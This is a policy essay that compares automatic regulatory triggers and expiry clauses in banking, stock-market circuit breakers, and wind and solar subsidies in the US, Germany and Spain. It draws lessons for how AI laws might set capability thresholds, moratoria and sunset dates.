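Supervisory experience is harder to transfer from banking to AI than a formula is. The Federal Reserve increased its Silicon Valley Bank team from about eight people to about 20 after it became a large bank, but the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. The European Commission's unit for evaluating AI models had 36 people to cover the whole industry when it began enforcement.

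## Automatic action in finance: failing banks and trading halts

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew of serious weaknesses but were free to wait. Prompt corrective action, a system Congress adopted in 1991, gives regulators much less freedom to delay once a bank runs short of capital. Capital is what would remain for a bank's owners if it sold its assets at their recorded values and repaid its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. A bank faces tighter restrictions as its capital falls below each of several fixed levels, and the regulator must normally close it when almost none remains.

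### Why Congress bound the regulators

Between 1980 and 1994, 1,617 American banks and 1,295 savings and loan institutions, which specialized in home mortgages, closed or needed financial help. Resolving them cost $197.6 billion. In *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), the inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve list excessive forbearance among the causes analysts often cited. Regulators had kept troubled institutions open for long periods in the hope that they would recover.

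Waiting was dangerous because the owners of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose. Suppose a bank with $1 million of capital can make an investment that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $12 million. On average the investment loses $1 million. But if it fails, the owners lose only their $1 million and the deposit insurer pays the other $11 million. The owners' expected stake is therefore $5.5 million if the bank gambles and $1 million if it doesn't. If the bank had $12 million of capital, the owners would bear the whole loss, and gambling would reduce their expected stake to $11 million.

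Regulators already had the power to intervene. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards. In about half the cases, supervision neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. A Treasury study from the same year noted a common allegation that regulators lacked the incentive to use their powers, but found it almost impossible to establish whether they had delayed improperly.

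A regulator who closes a failing bank faces immediate protests from its owners and borrowers, so it is tempting to wait because the bank might recover. The threat of closure therefore suffered from the time-inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described, and Congress responded with rules that bound regulators as well as banks.

### Five levels of capital

The law sorts banks into five categories. These were the ratios in force during the financial crisis:

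| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage ratio | Main mandatory steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | No new deposits through brokers without the FDIC's permission |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | No dividends; limits on growth; a plan to restore capital |
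| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Limits on executives' pay; at least one further measure, such as raising capital or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | – | Receiver or conservator takes over within 90 days |

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity, and total capital adds items such as some long-term debt and reserves for bad loans. The first two ratios compare capital with risk-weighted assets, while the leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with all assets. A bank must pass all three tests to be adequately capitalized, so one with ratios of 9, 6 and 3.5 percent is undercapitalized. A bank falls into the lowest category if its tangible equity is 2 percent of assets or less. Under the federal rules in eCFR, a well-capitalized bank now needs 8 percent Tier 1 capital and must also meet a separate common equity test. The 2 percent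 threshold has not changed.

Some of these triggers are fully automatic, such as the ban in the U.S. Code on dividends that would leave a bank undercapitalized. An undercapitalized bank must generally submit its plan within 45 days. The regulator has more choice in how it deals with a significantly undercapitalized bank, but it must take some action.

The 90-day rule still allows forbearance if the regulator and the FDIC agree on a different course and document why it would better limit the insurer's losses. After 270 days, they must appoint a receiver or conservator unless they certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail.

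### Prompt closures and heavy losses

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first severe test, and regulators largely did what the law required. From January 2006 to March 2010, 117 banks became critically undercapitalized. The inspectors general found that regulators closed 105 of them within 90 days and used permitted extensions to close the other 12 within 129 days. In GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), federal regulators say the rule helps state officials, who often face strong pressure to keep a failing bank open. It also gave potential buyers time to inspect the bank before it closed. However, the government rescued some of the largest banks under emergency powers.

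The system was much less successful at saving banks or protecting the insurance fund. GAO counted 569 banks that fell below the minimum capital levels between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, and each failure cost the fund money. Only 30 of the 569 were open, adequately capitalized and off the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the restrictions.

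The inspectors general estimated that failures between 2006 and 2010 cost the fund 25 percent of the banks' assets, compared with 20.6 percent between 1980 and 1994. The estimate was preliminary, and the later crisis was much more sudden, so the comparison does not show that the triggers made losses worse. GAO made a better comparison, between banks that failed in the later crisis. The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets at banks that had triggered the restrictions and 29.1 percent at those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found losses one to three percentage points lower in the first group, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had only 25 banks, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

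The system may also have prevented some failures, which these figures would not include. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid triggering the restrictions. The head of the agency that supervises national banks credited the system with helping to prevent any bank failures from June 2004 to February 2007, though the economy was also strong then.

### Why capital gave so little warning

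A bank's reported capital falls only when the bank records a loss. If a property developer is running out of money, the bank may keep the loan on its books at full value until the developer misses payments or an examiner objects. Capital is therefore a lagging indicator, one that changes after the condition it is meant to reveal. At the failed banks the inspectors general studied, examiners assigned one of the two worst overall ratings a median of 275 days before failure, while capital fell below the minimum a median of 107 days before.

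Congress had expected banks to pass through the categories one by one, leaving time to correct their problems. But 20 of the 108 failed banks that the inspectors general examined fell straight from adequate capital or better to the critical level. Nearly all of the 45 national banks that failed between January 2008 and July 2010 had, a year before failure, reported much more capital than the law required for the top category.

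Regulators did close banks earlier than in the 1980s, as measured by the banks' own accounts. One quarter before failure, the median bank reported equity of 1.76 percent of assets, compared with minus 1.03 percent between 1980 and 1994. But independent advisers valued failed banks' assets at a median of 36 percent below their recorded value. A bank reporting $100 million of assets and $1.76 million of equity owed $98.24 million, so if its assets were worth only $64 million, it was short by more than $34 million. The valuations assumed an immediate sale, which exaggerates the shortfall, but even a much smaller discount would have wiped out the reported equity.

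Regulators often knew about the danger earlier. GAO found that they had placed 82.5 percent of 252 failed banks on watch or review lists during the banks' last two years, typically 631 days before failure. Yet among the 60 banks GAO reviewed that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Regulators did not have to act on the early warnings, and the indicator that required action came too late.

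### Attempts to add earlier triggers

GAO tested several other indicators against the failures of the crisis and found that unpaid loans, a shortage of easily sold securities and heavy lending to one sector all helped predict failure one to two years ahead. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in unpaid loans raised a bank's estimated chance of failing within a year from 2.8 to 7.8 percent. At the start of 2008, GAO's combined model put the average risk at about 20 percent for banks that later failed without triggering the capital rules, and about 3 percent for healthy banks.

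Even among banks with a 20 percent risk of failure, four in five will survive the year if the model is accurate. Closing them all would be absurd, but limiting their growth might be reasonable. So an early trigger is easier to defend if it imposes only a mild duty, and severe duties require stronger evidence.

Of 29 specialists GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to modify the system. The changes they favoured most were taking more account of each bank's risks, raising the capital thresholds and adding a second trigger, such as the quality of a bank's loans. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, recommended measuring how well a bank could cover its nonperforming assets, a figure that depositors and business customers could also use as a warning. Raising the capital thresholds would be the simplest reform, but the triggers would still rely on accounts that record losses late.

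Congress tried in 1991 to create triggers that would take effect earlier. The same law required regulators to set numerical standards for the quality of banks' assets and earnings, and to take formal action against banks that missed them. In 1994, after complaints about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the requirement for numbers, and the regulators issued broad guidelines instead. The Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to set early triggers for large banks using forward-looking measures. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never completed it, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

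Regulators also declined to ask Congress for the additional triggers that GAO recommended in 2011. FDIC officials said that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one, and that the public might see explicit limits as restrictions on lending. Regulators had also warned the inspectors general that banks would find ways around fixed limits. These objections have some merit, but examiners left to their discretion have also been slow to act. In 2018 the FDIC told Signature Bank in New York to correct weaknesses in its plans for meeting withdrawals. Some of these problems remained in March 2023, when the FDIC took enforcement action one day before the bank failed.

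Signature and Silicon Valley Bank both had strong capital ratios at the end of 2022, so prompt corrective action did nothing to stop either failure. GAO then asked Congress to require triggers based on factors other than capital. GAO reports that Congress had not acted by February 2026.

An AI law triggered by deaths or large financial losses would also rely on a late indicator. Training compute is available much earlier but, like GAO's risk model, is better suited to starting tests and monitoring than to justifying a shutdown.

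### China's four-day circuit breaker

A stock-market circuit breaker stops trading automatically when prices move too far in one day. The pause is supposed to interrupt panic and give investors time to find out what is happening. China proposed one in September 2015, after a summer crash in which the main Shanghai index fell by more than 40 percent, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*

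The rule took effect on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. It was tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index rose or fell 5 percent from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 percent, trading stopped for the rest of the day.

The index reached both thresholds on the first day. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) reports that the first halt came at about 1.13 pm and that prices fell sharply again when trading resumed. On 7 January the market closed for the day by 9.58 am, according to Inquirer Business' *Chinese stock markets suspended for day after shares fall 7%* (2016). It had opened at 9.30, so investors had less than 15 minutes to trade, excluding the halt.

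The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days. By then share prices had fallen 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. A spokesman quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) denied that the mechanism was the main cause of the slump, but admitted that its negative effect had "outweighed its positive effect".

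Investors had another reason to sell that week. During the 2015 crash China had banned shareholders with more than 5 percent of a company from selling, and the ban was due to expire on 8 January. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) reports predictions that these shareholders might sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares. Prices also kept falling after the suspension, and the Shanghai index lost about 5 percent on 11 January.

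### The magnet effect

Critics blamed the circuit breaker for a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell as the market nears a threshold because they fear a halt will trap them. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994, showing that traders may sell earlier and so make a halt more likely.

For example, a fund may need to raise cash today. Selling everything at once would cost it 1 percent more than selling gradually, but being unable to sell until tomorrow would cost it 4 percent. The fund will sell at once if it thinks the chance that the market will close early exceeds 25 percent. Its sale pushes the index closer to the threshold, which gives the next fund more reason to sell.

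There are also theoretical reasons to expect the opposite: investors who think prices have fallen too far may buy before the halt, and a pause gives others time to bring in money. The data are hard to interpret because a market that has lost 5 percent in a morning was already falling fast, and prices would often keep falling quickly near the threshold even if traders ignored it.

The evidence for a magnet effect is mixed. In a 2003 study of Taiwan, where the exchange limited how far each share could move in a day, Cho and colleagues found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but they found only weak evidence of this at the lower one. An analysis of price movements within the trading day in China found no magnet effect, though many critics had assumed there was one. The speed of the second fall on both days fits the theory, but two days are too few to separate the effect of fear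 of the halt from that of the bad news that had already driven prices down 5 percent.

Analysts quoted by Fortune thought the Chinese thresholds were too low and too close together. American circuit breakers, which apply only to falls, leave much more room:

| | China, January 2016 | United States, since 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| First 15-minute halt | 5% | 7% |
| Second 15-minute halt | None | 13% |
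| Market closes for the day | 7% | 20% |
| Further fall from the first halt to closure | 2.1% | 14% |

After the first halt, a Chinese index that started the day at 100 stood at 95 and had to lose only two more points before trading ended for the day. An American index would stand at 93 and have to lose 13 more. When trading resumes, American investors therefore have much less reason to fear that they will soon be unable to sell. In March 2020, American trading halted at the first threshold on four days, and the market never reached the second.

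The United States had learned this from a similar failure. On 27 October 1997, the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, about 4.5 percent, which halted trading for half an hour. Within half an hour of the market reopening, the index was down 550 points, about 7 percent, and the market closed early. The exchanges had defined the thresholds in points, so each one represented a smaller percentage as share prices rose. The following year they switched to percentages and set the thresholds much further apart.

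Banks and traders respond differently to an approaching threshold because a bank has some control over its own capital ratio. It can raise money or lend less, though it can also delay recording losses. A single trader cannot keep a national index above a threshold and can only try to sell before everyone else. AI laboratories would be in a similar position to traders if a law halted training once the industry as a whole reached a certain capability. No laboratory could prevent the halt by slowing down alone, so each would have a reason to finish its next model before the halt. A threshold based on each laboratory's own models would give laboratories less reason to hurry.

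## Laws and tax credits that expire on a set date or condition

Builders of American wind farms have rushed to finish before a tax credit ran out, much as traders in Shanghai rushed to sell before a trading halt could stop them. The credit had a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

If legislators do nothing, a review clause leaves the law as it is, a sunset clause ends it, and a tightening trigger like Skladany's starts the stricter duty. A divided legislature therefore helps firms if a burden is about to expire, and hurts them if a subsidy is about to expire.

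### Why legislatures write laws that end

Most of the legislation that Congress enacts is temporary, according to the law professor Gersen (2007) in *Temporary Legislation*. He thinks legislators should generally prefer temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognized risk. They can act while they still know little, any mistakes in the law end when it expires, and they reconsider the question when they know more. A later legislature can also let the law expire without needing the votes to repeal it.

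The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás (2015) extends the argument to new technology. When regulators cannot predict how a product will develop, she recommends either temporary rules that they test and review systematically, or "sunrise clauses", which set out constraints on a coming technology, such as safety measures, before they apply, so that innovators have time to adjust. Sunrise clauses closely resemble the triggers in AI law. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), she suggests that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for long-run certainty, because people cannot depend on a law that no longer fits society either. That may be true for citizens over several decades, but investors have to recover their money within the life of one project.

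In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses give legislators better information or more flexibility. She also rejects the claim that these clauses restrain spending by making Congress face a programme's full cost at each renewal, since budget rules have exceptions and temporary laws create costs beyond the period Congress counts. Another objection is that every renewal gives lobbyists and individual legislators a new chance to demand something in return.

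Legislators can also renew laws out of habit. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which summarizes a study of American states by Jones and Quandt, concludes that sunset laws work best when legislators might let a law expire. Otherwise the dates become symbolic. But a believable threat of expiry worries investors who depend on the law.

### Two laws that lapsed

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new one at every renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that Congress has generally used these renewals to amend the law, as Gersen would hope. In 2024, for example, Congress wrote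 the FBI's approval procedures for searching Americans' data into the statute.

In 2026 the bargaining failed. Congress moved the expiry date from April to June, the House voted down a further extension, and Section 702 lapsed for the first time on 12 June. Surveillance continued because a court had approved a year of it in March, and the law keeps such approvals in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026)). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports one advocacy group's calculation that the approval runs until 17 March 2027. In early December Section 702 was still lapsed, and Congress had not decided whether to restore it through the annual defence bill.

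The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share data about cyberattacks with each other or the government. It expired at the end of September 2025, although a House committee had voted unanimously to renew it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal that lacks his amendment on free speech. Congress has since revived the law for short periods in government funding bills, with lapses in between. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked for a ten-year extension in November. The House's defence bill included the ten-year extension, but the Senate's did not.

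The theory of waiting predicts that firms will keep using systems they have already paid for and put off building new ones. One person's impression of the law's effect on companies fits this prediction. Michael Daniel, who heads an alliance of firms that share such data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" among existing participants. But he thought the law's uncertain status might have discouraged other organizations from starting to share data or expanding what they share.

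### Six lapses in the wind tax credit

Much better data are available for the wind industry. In 1992 Congress created the production tax credit, which pays the owner of a wind farm for each unit of electricity the farm produces in its first ten years. The credit was worth 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2012. At that rate, a 100-megawatt wind farm running at 32 percent of its capacity, the average for farms of that period, would earn about $6.2 million a year, or $62 million over ten years. Until 2013, a farm had to be in service by the expiry date to qualify. An owner who finished a day late could lose the whole sum unless Congress renewed the credit.

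Congress let the production tax credit for wind expire six times between 1999 and 2015 and renewed it retroactively each time. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Electricity Production Tax Credit*.

| Credit expired | Congress renewed it | New wind capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 1999 | 17 December 1999 | Fell by more than 90% in 2000 |
| 31 December 2001 | 9 March 2002 | Fell by about three-quarters in 2002 |
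| 31 December 2003 | 4 October 2004 | Fell by about three-quarters in 2004 |
| 31 December 2012 | 2 January 2013 | Fell by 92% in 2013 |
| 31 December 2013 | 19 December 2014 | Rose to nearly 5 gigawatts in 2014 |
| 31 December 2014 | 18 December 2015 | Rose to more than 8 gigawatts in 2015 |

The largest fall in gigawatts installed followed the shortest lapse in the tax credit. According to the trade publication Recharge, developers installed a record 13.2 gigawatts of wind power in 2012 and only 1.1 gigawatts in 2013, even though Congress renewed the credit within two days of its expiry. A wind farm usually takes three to four years to develop, so developers who had run out of projects in December could not have new ones ready soon after the January renewal.

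Congress also changed the deadline in 2013, so that a developer only had to start construction in time, either by beginning physical work or by spending 5 percent of the project's cost. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Wind power capacity additions expected to increase in last quarter of 2014* (2014) gives this change as another reason for the low figure in 2013, since developers no longer had to finish by December. The change also helps explain why two lapses of almost a year each did so little visible damage, because developers who had started in time could keep building during them.

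New capacity also fell in 2010, even though the credit was in force. The causes were the recession, cheap natural gas and a shortage of investors with enough taxable income to use the credit.

### Lost investment or earlier investment?

If developers hurried to finish in 2012 what they would otherwise have built in 2013, the fall in 2013 overstates the harm. Doubt about whether a subsidy will be renewed can speed up investment, though doubt about a future burden usually slows it down. Suppose a wind farm would earn a profit of 10 million dollars if built now with the credit. Next year's turbines will be better, so waiting would earn 14 million if the credit is renewed but only 2 million if it isn't. Ignoring interest, the owner should wait only if the chance of renewal is above two-thirds. At a 30 percent chance, waiting has an expected profit of 5.6 million, so the owner builds now.

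The 30 percent figure is an estimate, from *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty* (Chen 2024), of how likely developers thought renewal was in 2011. Chen modeled developers with permission to connect to the grid as choosing each year whether to build or wait. He estimated the cost of building a wind farm using data from the later 2010s, when Congress had guaranteed the credit several years ahead. He then attributed the unexplained surges in building before earlier deadlines to doubts about renewal.

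Chen used the model to simulate what developers would have done if they had been sure of renewal. In the simulation, they started 53 percent fewer projects in 2011 and an average of 24 percent more in each year from 2012 to 2018. The total number of projects over the period hardly changed, but the delayed ones started about three and a half years later and used taller, cheaper and more productive turbines. Total capacity was 6.3 percent higher and output 8.7 percent higher. Chen put the gain to society at $5.9 billion, after counting the cost of cutting emissions later.

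So the expiry dates seem to have reduced the quality of the country's wind farms more than their number. The estimate depends on some strong assumptions. Chen assumes that developers who saw the credit lapse would expect it never to return, although Congress had always brought it back. He also treats a cash grant available from 2009 as equivalent to the credit. The grant was certain to end after 2012, so part of that year's rush may reflect a known deadline rather than doubt about renewal.

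In one simulation, Chen kept the average chance of renewal the same but let developers learn whether the tax credit would be renewed before deciding whether to build. This advance notice produced only 14 percent of the gain from guaranteeing renewal. The other 86 percent came from raising the credit's expected value.

Barradale (2010), in *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment*, traces much of the volatility to negotiations over long-term contracts between wind farms and electricity companies. The two sides struggle to agree on a price for the next twenty years when a renewed credit might soon make the power much cheaper to supply. She therefore disputes that the empty years after the credit lapsed show that nobody could build wind farms profitably without it. Chen's estimates partly support this, since only about 22 percent of the farms in his data would have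 made no profit without the credit. Uncertainty thus hurried developers before each deadline and made them wait after it, as Bernanke's rule would predict once a decision from Congress was close.

Developers still rushed to build when Congress replaced the credit's sudden expiry with a gradual reduction. In 2015 Congress announced that the credit would shrink by 20 percentage points a year for wind farms started after 2016, and the U.S. Energy Information Administration attributes most of the increase in capacity scheduled for 2019 to this phase-out. Farms started in 2019 received 40 percent of the full credit, as announced, but Congress later raised the credit for farms started in 2020 from nothing to 60 percent. Developers who relied on the original schedule and hurried to start in 2019 therefore received a smaller credit than those who waited until 2020.

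### A subsidy that would end when emissions fell

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was meant to remove the recurring deadlines. It created tax credits for any power plant without greenhouse gas emissions. The credits would begin to phase out only after annual emissions from American electricity production had fallen to 25 percent of their 2022 level, or after 2032, whichever came later. Plants whose construction began in the following year would still receive the full credit. The credit would drop to 75 percent of its full value for plants begun the year after, then to 50 percent, then to zero.

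This gave investors a guaranteed minimum period and probably a much longer one. To meet the condition by 2032, emissions would have had to fall by about 13 percent a year for ten years. At 5 percent a year, they would have reached the target in 2049. Investors could use published emissions figures to predict the end years ahead, which nobody could do with a vote in Congress. No single company could move the total much, so developers could do little to manipulate it.

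The emissions condition was less suited to controlling public spending, because it tracked the country's need for clean power rather than whether that power still required a subsidy. Even if solar panels had become cheap enough to sell without help, the credit would have continued as long as old gas plants kept running. Germany's formula for solar subsidies instead cut the rate for new projects faster when firms installed more.

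Congress abandoned the condition in July 2025, only six months after the new credits became available. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a wind or solar farm qualifies only if its construction began by 4 July 2026 or it is in service by the end of 2027. Other technologies, such as nuclear and geothermal power, kept the full credit if construction begins by the end of 2033, after which the credit declines in the same three steps on fixed dates. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences says the law dismantled most of the 2022 Act's support for clean energy under a president who thought wind and solar had unfair advantages.

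A solar farm due to start construction in 2029 thus lost a credit it would have received in full under the 2022 Act. Its developer may already have paid for land, permits and a place in the queue for a grid connection. Projects already operating kept their credits, and those close to construction had a year to start. In August 2025 the Treasury made that deadline harder to meet by requiring wind farms and most solar farms to begin physical work, where spending 5 percent of the cost had previously counted as a start.

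The new deadlines gave developers the same reason to hurry as the old ones. Those who started in time generally have about four years to finish, so the rush could keep installations high and hide the loss of later projects until 2030.

The tax credit that Congress had to renew every year or two supported new wind farms for three decades. The 2022 Act's credit was designed to last until at least 2032, but it lost its two main technologies almost at once. Politics probably explains the difference better than drafting does. Members of both parties had voted for many of the short renewals, often in large budget packages, whereas only Democrats voted for the 2022 Act and only Republicans voted for its partial repeal.

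### Expiry dates in AI laws and bills

The House version of the same 2025 budget law would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters expected the pause to spare companies fifty different sets of rules and give Congress time to write a national one. Some senators tried to save the plan by shortening it to five years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Obernolte and Trahan proposed a pause of only three years in their 2026 draft.

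A short moratorium is easier to pass because opponents know it will end, but it is worth less to anyone building for the long term. A data centre that opens on the first day of a three-year moratorium and operates for ten years would spend seven of them under whatever rules come next. As the end approached, its owner would have to guess whether Congress would renew the moratorium, much as wind developers in 2012 had to guess whether it would renew their tax credit.

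Whether AI companies would also rush depends on how the law treats models released before the moratorium ends. Wind developers hurried because a farm finished in time kept its credit for ten years. AI companies would likewise have a strong reason to release models early, perhaps before they had finished testing them, if models already on the market stayed exempt from state laws, but they would gain little if those laws applied to every model again. California's proposed temporary halt to AI self-improvement could instead cause a rush when it ended, since laboratories could prepare experiments during the halt and start them all that day.

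Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, included a sunset clause that would have ended those duties in May 2025. The legislature extended the act to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty in the same session. The expiry date may have prompted that revision, although legislators could have amended a permanent law too.

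California, New York and Illinois chose yearly recommendations for their frontier laws instead of an expiry date. An expiry date would have forced legislators to reconsider the threshold of 10^26 operations and given developers little reason to delay a model, since they benefit when a duty ends. But the public would have borne the risk. One committee chair has kept the cybersecurity law on short extensions for more than a year despite support from both parties, and a legislator who opposed AI regulation could do the same to an expiring AI safety law.

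## Promises to investors: solar subsidies in Germany and Spain, and the American savings banks

When Congress ended the 2022 tax credits for most new wind and solar farms, farms already in operation kept theirs. Germany's solar subsidies had treated new and existing plants differently from the start. Under the Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000, grid operators had to buy solar electricity at a rate set by law, and consumers paid the extra cost through their bills. The rate for new plants fell over time, but each plant kept its starting rate for 20 years. The law could therefore adapt to cheaper panels without cutting payments to people who had already invested.

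### A subsidy that fell as people built

Germany's first solar rate was 51 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the law cut it by 5 percent a year for plants built from 2002 on. These figures come from *Compulsive Policy Making* (Hoppmann and colleagues, 2014), a history of the policy based on interviews and more than 700 documents. A fixed cut works well only if panels get cheaper as fast as legislators expected. A 2009 amendment therefore made the cut depend partly on how much capacity developers had just installed. Installations were a proxy for profit, since heavy building suggested the rate was too generous.

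Bundesnetzagentur's *Degressions- und Vergütungssätze für Strom aus solarer Strahlungsenergie*, a notice from the German network regulator, gives the calculation for 2012. The basic cut was 9 percent. The law added 3 percentage points if developers had registered more than 3,500 megawatts in the twelve months to September, and 3 more for each further 1,000 megawatts, up to 15 added points. Developers had registered about 5,200 megawatts, so the cut was 9 + 6 = 15 percent. For a small rooftop system, the rate fell from 28.74 to 24.43 cents.

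A household whose panels produced 9,000 kilowatt-hours a year would have earned about €2,587 a year if it finished installing them in December 2011, but €2,199 if it finished in January. Over 20 years the delay would have cost it almost €7,800. Many people hurried, and the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rechtsrahmens für Strom aus solarer Strahlungsenergie* (2012), the bill that replaced this formula, attributes the rush to everyone knowing that a cut was coming. The size of the cut was harder to predict, because the published formula based it on how much everybody else built. PV Tech's *Germany set for 15% FiT cut in 2012* reports that many in the industry had expected 12 percent rather than 15.

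The new formula replaced the yearly step with small monthly ones. Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Naturschutz und Reaktorsicherheit* (2012), the committee report on the bill, calls it a "breathing cap". It set a target range of 2,500 to 3,500 megawatts of new capacity a year for 2012 and 2013, and the monthly cut depended on how far installations were from that range:

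| Yearly installations | Monthly cut in the rate for new plants |
|---|---|
| More than 4,000 MW above the range | 2.8% |
| More than 3,000 MW above | 2.5% |
| More than 2,000 MW above | 2.2% |
| More than 1,000 MW above | 1.8% |
| Up to 1,000 MW above | 1.4% |
| Within the range | 1.0% |
| Up to 500 MW below | 0.75% |
| Up to 1,000 MW below | 0.5% |
| Up to 1,500 MW below | None |
| More than 1,500 MW below | None, and a single rise of 1.5% |

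For example, developers installed 4,990 megawatts between July 2012 and June 2013, 1,490 above the range. pv magazine's *Germany* (2013) reports that the rate therefore fell by 1.8 percent a month from August to October. A household that finished a month late now lost 1.8 percent of the rate instead of 15 percent, although a year of such cuts would still have lowered the rate by almost 20 percent.

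### When the formula was too slow

The price of a complete solar system fell by about 22 percent a year, from €4.30 per watt in 2008 to €2.05 at the end of 2011, according to Hoppmann and colleagues. The 2009 formula cut subsidies too slowly to match. For 2010 it prescribed a basic cut of 8 to 10 percent, plus one percentage point if yearly installations exceeded 1,500 megawatts. Developers installed about 3,800 megawatts in 2009, more than twice that threshold.

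Parliament therefore stepped in repeatedly. In 2010 it added one-off cuts of 10 percent in July and 3 percent in October, and strengthened the formula for the following year. In 2011 it allowed part of the next cut to take effect early if developers built too much in the spring. The German Environment Ministry's *Environment Minister Röttgen* presents this change as an agreement with the solar industry, made after rates had fallen by a third in little more than a year. In 2012 parliament cut the rate for a 10-kilowatt roof system to 19.50 cents from April, three months after the formula had cut it to 24.43 cents.

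The falling rate barely affected installations at first. Developers added about 7.4 gigawatts in 2010, 7.5 in 2011 and, according to Recharge, 7.6 in 2012. By December 2012 the rate for a small roof was 17.45 cents, 39 percent less than a year earlier, and building finally slowed. In one later twelve-month period developers added only 1.437 gigawatts, far below the target range of 2.4 to 2.6, and the rate stopped falling for the first time, Recharge reported.

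Nuñez-Jimenez, Knoeri and colleagues (2020), in *Can designs inspired by control theory keep deployment policies effective and cost-efficient*, observe that automatic adjustment ended the surges in Germany and Spain, but that both countries then missed their targets for new solar capacity. They simulated the decisions of about 20,800 German households and firms and found that better formulas, recalculated every month, could have followed the targets more closely and at lower cost. But they had fitted the model to what Germans actually built, and legislators in 2009 did not have that data. Germany later returned to a fixed schedule that cuts the rate by 1 percent every six months (pv magazine's *Germany reduces feed-in tariffs for solar up to 1 MW*).

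The 20-year promise made each mistake in setting the rate expensive. If the rate was one cent per kilowatt-hour too high for the 7.5 gigawatts built in a single year, consumers overpaid by about €67 million a year, or €1.35 billion over 20 years. The yearly cost of the solar subsidies above the market price of the power rose from €1.47 billion in 2007 to €6.8 billion in 2011. Parliament could slow this growth, but it could not reduce the payments it had already promised without breaking its word.

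### What the guarantee was worth, and to whom

A guaranteed income makes it cheaper to borrow. Repaying a loan of €100 over 20 years takes €10.19 a year at 8 percent interest but only €7.36 at 4 percent. If the guarantee persuaded banks to charge the lower rate, a plant financed entirely by debt could cover its loan with 28 percent less income, and consumers could pay a smaller subsidy. In Germany's early boom, yearly installations rose from 9 megawatts in 1999 to more than fifteen times as much in 2003. It is hard to tell from this how much the guarantee lowered interest rates, because the government was also offering cheap loans and the guaranteed price had become much more generous.

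Parliament's repeated changes did not affect the rates paid to existing plants. In 2012 the committee also removed a clause that would have let the government adjust future rates by decree, and replaced it with the automatic formula. The legislators evidently valued predictability, even though they had just overridden the previous formula.

But the guarantee covered only owners of solar plants. A company that had built a factory to make solar panels depended on the rate for future plants, which parliament could change at any time. *Novellierungen der Vergütung und Abrechnung nach dem EEG 2012* (2012), a client briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, says that the changes affected installed plants less than the industry that had grown up around them.

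In AI, a model already on the market resembles an installed solar panel, while a data centre is more like the panel factory, because much of its income will come from models that nobody has trained yet. The European Union's exemptions for existing AI systems therefore do little for an investor in a new data centre, who mainly needs to know how the law will treat the next generation of models.

### Spain changes the terms afterwards

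In 2007 Spain offered solar plants generous fixed rates without an effective limit on how much capacity could receive them. The government wanted about 400 megawatts by 2010, but developers added more than 2,500 in 2008 alone. As Nuñez-Jimenez and colleagues explain, the rates fell much more slowly than the price of panels, so investors made windfall profits and the yearly cost of the subsidies reached billions of euros. In 2008 Spain limited the capacity eligible for support and made the rates for new plants adjust automatically. New installations fell by more than 90 percent the next year, but the country still had to pay subsidies to the plants built during the boom while a financial crisis was straining its finances.

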